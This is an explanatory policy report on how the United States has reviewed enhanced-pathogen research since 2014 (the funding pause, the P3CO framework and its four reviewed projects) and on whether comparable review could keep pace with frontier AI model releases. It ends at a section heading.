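# Frontier AI releases in months, pathogen research review in years: could such review keep up?

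## What is being compared

Gain-of-function research is laboratory work that gives a biological agent, such as a virus, new or enhanced properties. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it is released. The two have little in common technically, but people make much the same argument about both, that some of the work could do harm on a very large scale and so someone should examine it before it goes ahead. The United States has been trying to do this with pathogens for more than a decade. It paused funding for certain experiments in 2014, replaced the pause with a review framework in 2017, and has rewritten its rules since. AI developers, meanwhile, release new models every few weeks or months.

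### Gain-of-function research

The U.S. Government (2014) defined gain of function as any modification of a biological agent that "confers new or enhanced activity". This definition covers a great deal of research that raises no concern. The policy dispute is about the small share of experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

The usual example is a pair of studies published in 2012 on H5N1, a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people but does not spread efficiently between them. Researchers genetically altered the virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of humans. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, some scientists value this work because it identified mutations that might let the virus change in the same way in nature. The difficulty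 is that a laboratory using this method has to make a more transmissible virus to find out whether one is possible.

Officials needed a narrower category than "gain of function" for review. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) gives the definition that the government adopted in 2017. A potential pandemic pathogen is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, or ePPP, is one that results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Because a pathogen must meet both criteria, the ePPP definition excludes mild viruses that spread fast and deadly ones that hardly spread. It also excludes pathogens circulating in nature, however dangerous, as well as routine surveillance and vaccine production.

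The government has since changed its terminology. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the "2026 policy" from here on, sets rules for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is a wider category. It is based on seven outcomes that an experiment might seek or risk, including resistance to treatment, a changed host range and the revival of an extinct agent. It covers harm to animals and plants as well as people.

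### Why funders look before the work starts

Once a virus has begun to spread between people, nobody can recall it the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty drug. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that these experiments need ethical scrutiny because a new pathogen might spread around the world if it escaped or someone released it.

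Two kinds of danger are involved. Biosafety concerns accidents: an infected laboratory worker, a leak. Biosecurity concerns theft and deliberate misuse. The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* makes the point that creating an especially dangerous pathogen is a biosafety risk in itself, even if no one ever means any harm. This is why review at the end, when the scientists submit their paper to a journal, would come too late. The hazard exists as soon as the pathogen does. (Publication adds a hazard of its own, since nobody can recall a method either. Experiments in 2001 that produced a mousepox strain able to defeat vaccines led to worries that somebody would try the same with smallpox.)

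The case for reviewing pathogen research in advance rests far more on how bad an accident could be than on any record of accidents. None of the literature GAO reviewed for its 2026 report identified an illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from this research. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed knew of none either, while the eighth said such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". The experts also split evenly on whether the work had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Reviewers therefore have to weigh a harm that may never happen against a benefit that experts dispute, which is unlikely to be quick.

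### Who reviews, and with what power

Most of the relevant money comes through the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), mainly from its National Institutes of Health (NIH). A scientist applies for a grant, outside experts score the proposal for scientific merit, and the agency decides whether to fund it.

The 2017 framework, known as P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight), added a department-level review. Before funding a proposal, the agency had to decide whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an ePPP. If so, it referred the proposal to a group of department officials. The group weighed the risks against the benefits, considered whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method, and judged whether the laboratory could do the work safely. It then sent a recommendation to the agency, which could disregard it and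 made the final decision itself.

The group could review only what the funding agencies referred to it, so review depended on the agencies noticing which projects needed it. GAO said in 2023 that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told its auditors that some readers might take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain".

The 2026 policy bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. Research that might fall into that category goes to a single government-wide review body, which replaces the department-level group. Like that group, the new body makes recommendations, and the funding agency still decides.

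The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, is not part of this chain. It advises the government on what the rules should be for biology that people could use for good or ill, but does not approve projects. It is also a small operation. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the board's official web page, lists five voting members out of a possible 25. The charter on the same page estimates about three meetings a year, but the list of meetings shows one in 2023, one in 2024 and none after that. The estimated running cost is $147,127 a year, plus a fifth of one employee's time. The board's latest assignment, which touches on AI, was to propose ways of handling computer models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

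All this gets its force from federal money. The 2017 framework covered only grant applications to HHS. A company that enhanced a pathogen at its own expense needed no such review unless the pathogen was on the government's list of "select agents". Anyone holding a select agent must register and accept inspections, regardless of who funds the work. White House officials could not tell GAO how much of this research is privately funded.

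The 2026 policy somewhat extends the reach of federal funding conditions. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must also look for privately funded work of this kind on its premises and report it every year. If it breaks the rules, it can lose federal funding for up to five years. An institution that takes no federal money is only strongly encouraged to comply. The government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research would take further legislation.

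The leading AI developers are companies funded by investors and sales, so a condition attached to research grants would hardly affect them. A review of AI would need some other source of authority, whatever its timetable.

### The life of a frontier model

To build a frontier model, the developer first trains a very large neural network, which is in effect a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights using text, code, images and other data until the network predicts the data well. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and the resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use.

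The developer then trains the model further, using tasks with graded answers and examples of good replies, and teaches it to refuse certain requests. The developer saves copies during training, so its staff can try an unfinished version well before there is a product. They may also use the model inside the company to write software or run experiments before the public has heard of it.

Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before the developer offers it to users. The developer or outsiders may do the testing. They might check whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, whether it can break into computer systems, or whether it keeps to the limits its operators have set.

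The developer then releases the model in one of two ways. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access can still withdraw the model, but one that publishes the weights cannot, because anyone may have made a copy. Publishing the weights is where AI most resembles the escaped virus. After release, developers retrain their models, connect them to new tools, and tighten or loosen the safeguards, sometimes without changing the product's name.

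A review could sit at several places along this path.

| Point of review | What the reviewer would have to go on | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main training run | A plan, and a forecast of what the model will be able to do | Nothing beyond preparation |
| During training | Saved copies of an unfinished model | The model may already have acquired dangerous capabilities |
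| Before wide use inside the company | A working model and early test results | Small teams have used the model |
| Before release | A finished model with its safeguards, and fuller test results | Staff may have relied on the model for weeks or months |
| Before a major update | Tests of the new version, and the old one's record in use | The public has come to depend on the earlier version |

Review before the main training run is the closest match to what American funders do with pathogens, since in both cases reviewers examine a proposal. It would also have the "reasonably anticipated" problem, probably to a worse degree. A virologist who sets out to make a flu virus airborne knows what she is trying to make, whereas a developer planning a larger training run can estimate the model's overall capability but often can't predict which particular abilities it will have.

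Reviewers who wait until there is a model to test have better evidence, but they can prevent less. A check just before release can protect the public from a dangerous product, but it can't stop earlier theft of the weights or harm the model might cause on the company's own systems during the review.

### Three meanings of "slow"

People who say review is too slow may have quite different complaints, which the example of a building permit helps distinguish.

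Rule-making time is the time a government or other body takes to write or replace the rules of review. For example, if a town decides to write its first building code, and the council commissions studies, holds hearings, and adopts the code three years later, the rule-making time is three years.

Decision time is how long a reviewer takes to decide on one project (or, in AI, one model) under existing rules. If a family applies to build a house and the planning office answers in six weeks, the decision time is six weeks. It can be short even where the rules took years to write, and a town with an excellent building code can still have a planning office that doesn't answer applications.

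The default during review determines whether work must stop or may continue until the decision. If a family must wait for approval before building a house, a slow office costs them money and keeps them in rented rooms. They hardly notice the delay if they may start building before the answer arrives, but the inspector may then find a finished house with people living in it.

The default also matters while a government is still writing its review rules. The government can forbid all research until the rules are ready, let scientists work without restriction, or do something in between, as the U.S. Government did in 2014. It stopped the affected experiments that it paid for under contracts but only asked scientists working on grants to pause voluntarily.

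All three quantities appear in the 2026 policy. The rule-making time is the 180 days agencies have to write their guidance. The new review body should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", but this is only part of the decision time. The 90 days begin when the body has the papers, after the scientist and the university have completed a full risk assessment, and end before the agency decides. The default is a suspension of federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research, which stays in force until the guidance and the review mechanisms are in place.

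A review body's effect on an AI developer would depend on how long it took to write its rules, how long it took to decide each case, and whether the developer could keep training or selling in the meantime. A body that took years to write its rules but decided each case in a week would affect a developer very differently from one that had its rules ready but took a year over each model. The question is therefore what would happen if a review body for frontier models matched US review of pathogen research in all three respects.

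## The 2014 to 2017 funding pause

The US government's first attempt to write general rules for enhanced pathogens took 1,159 days, and most of the research stopped during that time. It was the second such pause in three years. Flu researchers had voluntarily paused their own work in 2012, after the bird flu experiments in ferrets, and that pause also lasted far longer than planned.

### The bird flu papers

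Two laboratories did the experiments. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam mutated a wild H5N1 virus and then let it evolve in ferrets until it spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who works in Wisconsin and Tokyo, mutated a single H5N1 gene and put it into a milder flu virus. NIH had commissioned and paid for both projects after a panel it convened in 2006 asked for research on how bird flu might come to spread between people. Robert Webster, a virologist on that panel, recalled that its members had thought hard about biosafety but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

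Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, reprinted from Nature in May 2012, describes how NSABB reviewed the papers when they were ready to publish. On October 12, 2011, eight members began receiving the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after review. The whole board then spent five and a half weeks reviewing them. On November 21 it advised the journals to publish the conclusions but share the methods only with approved scientists and health officials, a restriction it had never recommended before.

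Four months later the board reversed itself. Flu researchers at a World Health Organization meeting had supported full publication, and NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that export-control rules and foreign freedom-of-information laws ruled out any quick way to share the data selectively. That left the board to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

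The board could evidently decide fast when it had to, but the government had no rule that would have brought the projects to anyone's attention before the viruses existed. In 2007, NSABB had asked for early reporting of risky projects, but scientists resisted cumbersome new procedures and little came of it. On March 29, 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the papers, the government issued a policy for identifying such work.

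In January 2012, virologists agreed to suspend their bird flu work. They meant to stop for 60 days, according to WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017), but the suspension lasted more than a year. Federal agencies used the time to write new biosafety guidelines. In February 2013, HHS adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund experiments that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, and later extended it to another bird flu, H7N9.

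### From laboratory accidents to a pause

The dispute might have ended there without a series of safety lapses at government laboratories in the summer of 2014. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, potentially exposing dozens of employees. On July 1, someone found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus. News then broke that the CDC had shipped a deadly flu virus to a laboratory that had asked for a harmless one. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made assurances about laboratory safety harder to believe.

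That July, Marc Lipsitch, who had argued for safer alternatives to the ferret experiments, helped convene about 20 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted a moratorium, as Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts, and others thought that too hostile to experiments. They settled on a call for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits, which hundreds of scientists signed. Hundreds also signed a rival statement, "Scientists for Science", expressing confidence in existing biosafety standards. In the same weeks, the longest-serving members of NSABB received emails ending their service, so the board would take up the question without them.

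On October 17, 2014, the government ordered both the moratorium and the assessment. It would release no new money for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more pathogenic, or more transmissible by the respiratory route, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Researchers could still test viruses found in nature, unless they expected the tests to enhance the viruses in these ways, and could work on isolated genes or computer models. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception by determining in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security".

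The pause affected few projects. NIH first wrote to researchers on 18 projects, and Collins later put the total at 21. By comparison, the NIH institute that sent the letters issued 1,008 grants in fiscal year 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Researchers complained about the pause within a week. KPBS's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) describes what they told NSABB at its October 22 meeting. Kanta Subbarao of NIH wanted to adapt the MERS virus to make mice ill, because scientists had no small animal in which to test a treatment. The pause would stop that work during an outbreak. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, had received a stop order that also covered her surveillance of circulating flu viruses. The U.S. Government responded in November that flu surveillance should continue unless it involved enhancing the viruses.

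Over the three years, NIH made exceptions to fund ten of the 21 projects, five on flu and five on MERS, McNeil (2017) reported in the New York Times article *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*. The other eleven never received an exception. When the pause ended, Collins told Science that those studies were "probably obsolete", according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

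### Where the 1,159 days went

The U.S. Government had planned a much shorter pause, lasting less than a year. NSABB and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, would deliberate for six months. Officials would then take three months to write and publish a policy.

| Phase | Dates | Days | Time planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the risk-benefit assessment | Oct 17, 2014 to May 5, 2015 | 200 | Six months for the first three phases together |
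| Carrying it out and drafting recommendations | May 5, 2015 to Jan 7, 2016 | 247 | |
| Consulting on the draft and finishing the report | Jan 7 to May 24, 2016 | 138 | |
| Writing the White House guidance | May 24, 2016 to Jan 9, 2017 | 230 | Three months for the last two phases together |
| Writing the HHS framework | Jan 9 to Dec 19, 2017 | 344 | |

NSABB's share was 585 days. Its first task was to advise on how someone else should assess the risks and benefits. On May 5, 2015, it approved a design for that assessment, which it published as a framework (NSABB, 2015). By then, the six months that the plan allowed for the whole question had already run out, in April.

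The contractor Gryphon Scientific carried out the assessment and published a draft in December 2015. The draft was about 1,000 pages long, according to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a report by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. NIH separately commissioned an ethical analysis.

Even at that length, the assessment could not establish how dangerous the research was. The risk from an experiment is roughly the chance that an accident lets the virus out, times the chance that the virus then spreads, times the harm if it does. Gryphon could model the spread and the harm, but it had too little data on accidents to estimate the chance of an escape. Instead, it estimated how much worse the same accident would be with the enhanced virus than with the natural one.

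The answer is a multiplier, which is hard to use without a starting figure. In a hypothetical example, an enhancement that raises the risk tenfold would turn a one-in-a-billion chance of a pandemic into one in a hundred million, which would worry few people, but it would turn a one-in-ten-thousand chance into one in a thousand. The multiplier also depends on which natural virus is used for comparison. For pandemic flu, Gryphon chose the 1918 strain, which is already so dangerous that no enhancement looked much worse. Comparison with a milder strain would have made the same experiments look riskier.

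Gryphon's assessment did not quantify the benefits. The working group's May 6 draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) praised the assessment as thorough but noted that it had not estimated how likely any benefit was or how much it would matter. The draft also conceded that, because risks and benefits were expressed in different terms, it was hard to determine whether the benefits justified the risks, which was much of what the government had wanted to find out.

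The assessment was more useful for sorting experiments. It identified some that would substantially raise the risk, such as making bird flu more transmissible between mammals. The working group found others much less worrying, including adapting human viruses to laboratory animals and making the faster-growing strains that vaccine makers use. The group therefore concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. Subbarao had asked for roughly that distinction in the first week of the pause.

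The board spent the rest of its time on consultation. As a federal advisory committee, NSABB is legally required to be transparent and to take public comment. It discussed a first draft in January 2016, and the National Academies held a two-day symposium on the draft in March, following an earlier symposium in December 2014. The working group then revised the draft extensively. By the time the full board met on May 24 to finish the report, there had been six public meetings, according to the summary NSABB (2016) published.

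The board recommended that a panel of experts from several fields review a project before an agency funded it if the project was likely to produce what officials would soon call an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP). It set out eight principles for those reviews, including that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. It considered drawing up a list of forbidden experiments but decided against doing so. It also wanted the government to find a way to oversee such research regardless of who funded it.

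The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had to turn the board's recommendations into policy. Gerald Epstein, who coordinated the work there, had warned the board that this would be easy for some recommendations and not for others. OSTP's six-page *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) came out 230 days after the board's meeting. It keeps the board's two-part definition and most of its eight principles, but postpones the question of private money until after a first evaluation.

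OSTP wrote its guidance for several departments, and it was not binding on any of them. Each agency was to set up and pay for its own review, and could lift its pause once it had done so. The pause therefore continued after the White House had finished its part.

HHS then took another 344 days to release its framework, on December 19, 2017. Four months in, Carrie Wolinetz, NIH's associate director for science policy, told NSABB only that the department was "considering a framework". Wolinetz (2017), in *Update on Federal Policy Development for Gain-of-Function Research*, gave no reason for the wait. The change of administration is the most obvious explanation, since OSTP had issued its guidance in the last days of Barack Obama's presidency and left the rest to officials who would serve under Donald Trump, but the only evidence is the timing. The framework was another six-page document, with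 eight criteria much like those in the guidance.

The board took about three times as long as planned, and the officials who wrote the policy took about six times as long as planned. Almost exactly half of the pause, 574 days, came after the board had delivered its advice. Contested benefits and missing accident data help explain the first half of the pause, but they explain the second half poorly, because officials already had the definition and the principles by then.

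### What stopped

The delay did little to increase the danger from the research, because the default was to stop. While officials deliberated, laboratories could not use new federal money to make these three kinds of virus more dangerous unless their projects had exceptions. An extra two years therefore did not expose the public to more of the experiments, but a few research groups with little power to shorten the delay lost time and results.

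The pause disrupted more research than the official list showed. At the board's May 2016 meeting, Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon Scientific, speaking as a member of the public, said that many researchers had stopped work because they feared the pause might apply to them. He asked for someone they could call to find out. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins told Undark that all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu was put on hold, although he was not proposing to create a new virus. He suspected that reviewers had misunderstood the work.

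Some projects were delayed beyond the end of the pause. Two flu proposals had passed scientific review in 2013, but their money then had to go to other work because of the pause. NIH released funds for the original experiments in 2019, after review under the new framework, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* from ASPR, the HHS office for preparedness.

### Was it worth it?

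Many virologists thought the pause had left the country less prepared for a pandemic. Matthew Frieman, who studies MERS at the University of Maryland, said in 2014 that it came at "potentially the worst time", with new cases appearing. Kawaoka predicted that it would slow progress on vaccines and antiviral drugs. Samuel Stanley, who chaired NSABB, said when the pause ended that he feared it "may have delayed vital research", though he was not speaking for the board.

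Most of this is prediction by people with a stake in the work. Subbarao's mouse is a more concrete case, since scientists could name the tests they couldn't run without it. But half of the ten exceptions went to MERS projects, so the damage to MERS research was probably smaller than she had feared. Anyone estimating the total loss faces the same difficulty Gryphon did, because nobody knows what the missing experiments would have found.

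Critics of the research complained instead that little had changed after three years. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, saw "less than meets the eye" in the new framework. He wanted independent panels and a requirement that benefits outweigh risks, not merely justify them. Lipsitch called it "a small step forward" but pointed to a flaw in the rule about safer methods. If a scientist asks whether a particular strain of bird flu could evolve to spread between ferrets, no safer method can answer with certainty, so the proposal will always pass that test. He thought the answer was not very useful anyway, because every strain in nature is different.

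Collins did not really disagree about the size of the change. In Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, he describes the new policy as "just a way of regularizing the process" that NIH had been using for exceptions. The framework did widen the scope. It replaced the 2013 bird flu rules, as NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) confirms, and applied to any pathogen that met the definition. That was a real improvement but a modest one after a three-year pause, so the scientists who resented the delay and the critics who were disappointed by the outcome could both be right.

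The pause was also narrow. It covered only three groups of viruses, so an experiment to make Ebola virus spread through the air would have fallen outside it. It applied only to federal funding, and the government could only encourage everyone else to stop. It reached Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands because NIH was paying for the experiments there. As the pause went on, some scientists wondered whether the work would move to foreign laboratories with other funders.

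Even within those limits, people disagreed about what the pause covered. NIH was funding a study of bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a US research organisation, with scientists from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. After COVID-19, some argued that the pause should have applied to this study. NIH reportedly told a House committee that the project had not met the criteria, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, cites a broader criticism that neither the pause nor the policies after it restricted the most dangerous experiments. On that view, the length of the pause hardly mattered for safety, because stopping work during review protects people only from experiments that officials recognise as needing review.

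## Four projects reviewed under the 2017 framework

The P3CO framework, which ended the pause, gave HHS a standing procedure for reviewing individual projects. HHS has reviewed four projects under it. These are probably the only projects reviewed nationwide, because HHS appeared to be the only federal agency that had set up a review in response to the White House's 2017 guidance (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

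### How a proposal moved through review

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) added a second review to the one that every grant application already went through. A proposal took this route:

1. Independent experts judged its scientific merit. Only proposals that passed went any further.
2. The funding agency decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an ePPP. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in this research, a programme officer picked out possible cases and a committee chose which to refer.
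3. The agency sent the proposal to the department, with an analysis of its risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks.
4. A group of department officials examined it. The framework called for expertise in biosafety, biosecurity, law, ethics and several other fields.
5. The group recommended funding, no funding, or funding on condition that the researchers changed certain experiments or took further precautions.
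6. The agency made the decision, wrote any conditions into the award, reported back to the department and the White House, and supervised the work.

The recommendation was not binding. HHS officials told GAO this was because the National Security Council had concluded that only a funding agency has the authority to award money and attach conditions to it.

The group applied eight criteria. The science had to be sound, and the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. The benefits had to justify the risks, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question equally well. The laboratory had to be able to work safely and respond to accidents. The other three criteria concerned responsible publication, a type of funding that allowed continuing oversight, and ethics. If a project failed any of the eight, the group had to recommend against it.

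A laboratory's capacity is fairly easy to check. HHS officials said the group looked at how well the institution had followed safety procedures in the past. Weighing benefits against risks is much harder, and Gryphon Scientific had not found a way to do it in its assessment. The framework left the group to make that judgment case by case.

The framework set no deadline for any of these steps. Projects had to wait for review before they could receive funding, but this applied only to federally funded work. The public radio station WFDD reported that, under the earlier bird flu rules, Ron Fouchier restarted his experiments with money from elsewhere while he asked NIH to approve them for its own funding.

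### The four projects

ASPR, which coordinated the group, lists these cases:

| Year referred | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu viruses could come to spread through the air | Funded in 2019, with conditions |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Funded in 2019, with conditions; support ended in August 2020 |
| 2019 | Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance, which included both ePPP and other work | ePPP work not funded; the rest funded until March 2021 |
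| 2024 | Undisclosed; mostly ePPP work | Nothing funded |

For the two projects referred in 2018, the group suggested changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks. NIAID made these changes conditions of the awards. The conditions included extra reporting, and GAO found them consistent with the group's advice.

The official accounts of the 2019 referral contradict each other. In January 2023, GAO reported that the group had found the proposal acceptable with additional safeguards, and that NIH funded it after a revision replaced the ePPP work with other methods. HHS gave a similar account on an earlier web page, saying that a subset of the ePPP work was acceptable with further precautions but that NIAID redirected all the money to other approaches. ASPR now says that the group found the ePPP parts "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed" and that NIAID recommended removing them.

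The words "as proposed" may partly reconcile these accounts, since a project that needs extra safeguards is not acceptable as it stands. But it is still unclear who stopped the work. In the earlier accounts NIAID was stricter than the reviewers, while in the current one the reviewers objected and NIAID accepted their objection. Either way, the government did not fund the ePPP experiments.

Even less is known about the 2024 project. HHS publishes descriptions of projects only if an agency funds them, and this was the only proposal that received no funding. Outsiders therefore don't know which pathogen it involved or which criteria it failed.

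### How long the reviews took

Six years passed between the two bird flu projects' peer review in 2013 and the release of their funding in 2019, but the review under the 2017 framework took up only a small part of that time.

NIAID had awarded the grants in 2013, and the experiments lost their funding only because of the 1,159-day pause. When the pause ended on December 19, 2017, officials had not decided what to do with the paused studies, according to UW–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*, a summary of a report in Science. NIAID referred the two projects for review in 2018. By February 27, 2019, the government had confirmed that it was funding both research groups, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Transparency needed around potentially dangerous experiments on deadly viruses*.

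That date came 435 days after the pause ended. The whole interruption therefore lasted at most 1,594 days, and the pause made up nearly three-quarters of it.

The 435 days include whatever time NIAID took to prepare the referrals, as well as the group's deliberations and the agency's final decision, so they don't show how long a review took. GAO puts both reviews in 2018, so neither can have taken more than a year, and they may have taken much less. ASPR gives only the years in which NIAID referred the projects, and nobody appears to have published the length of any P3CO review.

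On January 21, 2020, NPR reported that officials were weighing the risks and benefits of proposed experiments, according to ASCP's *US Officials To Discuss Proposals For Controversial Experiments With Dangerous Pathogens* (2020). The only project on ASPR's list that fits is the influenza centres, referred in 2019. If that was the project, its review had by then lasted at least three weeks, and possibly more than a year.

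The rules took more than three years to write, so critics can fairly call that part of the system slow. They have much less evidence about how long the decisions took. The public record for 2018 is consistent with a review of either six weeks or eleven months, and that difference would matter a great deal to a company waiting to release a product.

### The complaints about secrecy

So little is known about timing because HHS did the reviews in private. The public learned of the two approvals from Science in early 2019. UW–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*, another summary of Science's reporting, identifies the laboratories as those in Wisconsin and the Netherlands that started the controversy in 2011. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, protested in the Washington Post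 on February 27.

NIH (2019) responded on March 5 with a statement on its "commitment to transparency", which defended the experiments as crucial to staying ahead of a naturally evolving virus. HHS and NIH publicised the two projects but did not release the risk reviews. Cushman (2019) reported in *Why The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study* that a week after the statement, the Wisconsin laboratory was preparing to resume work and critics were still complaining about how it had won approval.

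Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) set out the objection in full in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*. They argued that reviewers of an ordinary grant can reasonably work in confidence, because a bad choice mostly wastes money that could have gone to better science. But a bad choice about an enhanced pathogen could start a pandemic, and they argued that the people exposed to that risk are entitled to know why officials accepted it. They wanted HHS to name the reviewers, draw most of them from outside government, and publish the risk assessment, including any dissent, before releasing money.

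They proposed two more approvals. One would come from state public health authorities, just as a high-security laboratory in Boston had needed local consent. The other would come from the NIH director or the HHS secretary. NIH's guidelines already required the director to approve certain experiments that make microbes drug-resistant, so it seemed strange to require less here.

These are good arguments, but each of these changes would probably make decisions take longer. The framework's best-known critics wanted more scrutiny of a handful of very dangerous experiments, not faster reviews, and they thought scientists could wait.

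HHS officials told GAO that they kept the reviews private because staff had faced threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research, and because publishing details of a proposal could compromise the applicants' intellectual property. NIH added that confidentiality let reviewers be candid. GAO accepted that some secrecy was necessary, but not this much. NIH publishes the selection criteria and qualifications for its ordinary peer reviewers, and GAO thought HHS could do something similar without naming anyone. GAO couldn't find out enough about the review group's members to judge whether they had the technical expertise for the job. In January 2026 GAO again found that HHS did not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public, although some HHS officials said they would support doing so.

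### Why there were so few

Agencies referred only four projects in more than six years. Two were left over from before the pause, and the other two were new proposals, one in 2019 and one in 2024. Either scientists were proposing very little work of this kind or agencies were failing to refer it.

GAO's main finding in 2023 was that HHS could not tell whether agencies had referred all the research that needed review, because the agencies chose what to refer and "reasonably anticipated" had no agreed meaning. HHS and CDC officials conceded that more clarity would help. NIH officials said the criteria were well defined and adequate, but NIAID had written its own guidance on applying them, which advised staff to err on the side of inclusion. GAO took this as a sign that staff had needed more than the criteria. For research in its own laboratories, NIH did not change its policy to require an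 ePPP check until September 2022, almost five years after the framework came out.

GAO recommended that HHS define the phrase. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and said it was waiting for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who had been unimpressed by the framework in 2017, says that agencies never sent most of the relevant projects for review. GAO found only that HHS had no assurance of seeing every proposal it should, which could be true whether HHS missed many proposals or none.

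The agencies reply that very little research met the definition. CDC told GAO that, as of September 2022, it had received no funding requests for ePPP work, and FDA said it had funded none. In a story carried by WFDD (2023), NIH's Lyric Jorgenson told NPR, "We are really talking about a small amount of research proposals." The advisory board had expected roughly this in 2016.

The best-known disputed case is EcoHealth Alliance's study of bat coronaviruses, which NIH funded without referring it for review. NIH officials told GAO they did not refer it because the viruses were not potential pandemic pathogens, since nobody had shown that they could infect humans. The officials also said NIH did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in people. HHS (2022) wrote in a letter to Congress that a virus that can attach to a human cell receptor in the laboratory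 may not be able to infect a person.

That is correct as biology, but it is a weak basis for deciding which projects to refer. Scientists do some of these experiments because they don't know what a virus can do. If an agency refers a project only when it already has evidence that the virus is dangerous to people, it will miss some of the surprises that review ought to catch. If it refers everything that might conceivably turn out badly, the group will have to review a lot of harmless virology.

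The number of referrals doesn't show who is right. There were two new referrals, while the 2014 pause affected 21 projects, but the pause also covered work that the advisory board later judged much less worrying. To test Ebright's claim, someone would need to read the proposals that NIAID considered but did not refer, and its reasons.

A list of named pathogens would avoid some of these arguments, but someone has to keep it up to date. In April 2021, an institution voluntarily told CDC about planned research that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. About seven months later, in November, CDC responded by adding hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus to its list of select agents. In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted results from a hybrid of two COVID-19 strains, which the new entry did not cover.

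### What four cases can show about capacity

The P3CO group received too few projects to test its capacity, meaning the number it could decide in a given time without a growing backlog. In its busiest year it received two, both on bird flu, after officials had already spent years arguing about that kind of experiment. It then received one in 2019 and no others until 2024. This record doesn't show whether the group could have handled ten projects a year, or how trying to would have affected the quality of its reviews.

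Even exact dates for all four reviews would not help much in predicting how quickly a review group would work under a heavy load. A group with only one case can give it full attention, so it might work faster than it would with many. It could also be slower than a busy group, because officials who meet once every few years have to work out each time how to apply the criteria.

The record shows that the procedure could change what researchers did. Two projects went ahead with new conditions and two did not get money for their ePPP work, whoever made the decision in 2019. The P3CO group also depended heavily on NIAID, which referred all the projects and had the final say on each one. A frontier AI reviewer that relied on developers to refer their own models would have a similar weakness, since a developer that judged its model harmless would never send it in. Requiring review of every frontier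 model would largely remove that problem, but it would give reviewers a steady flow of cases, which the P3CO group never had.

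## Rewriting the rules from 2020 to 2026

In January 2020, two years after adopting the P3CO framework, HHS asked NSABB how well the framework was working. The government took more than four years to produce a new policy, then gave everyone another year to prepare. The day before that policy was due to take effect, the White House ordered a replacement, which came out in July 2026.

### From the board's charge to the 2024 policy

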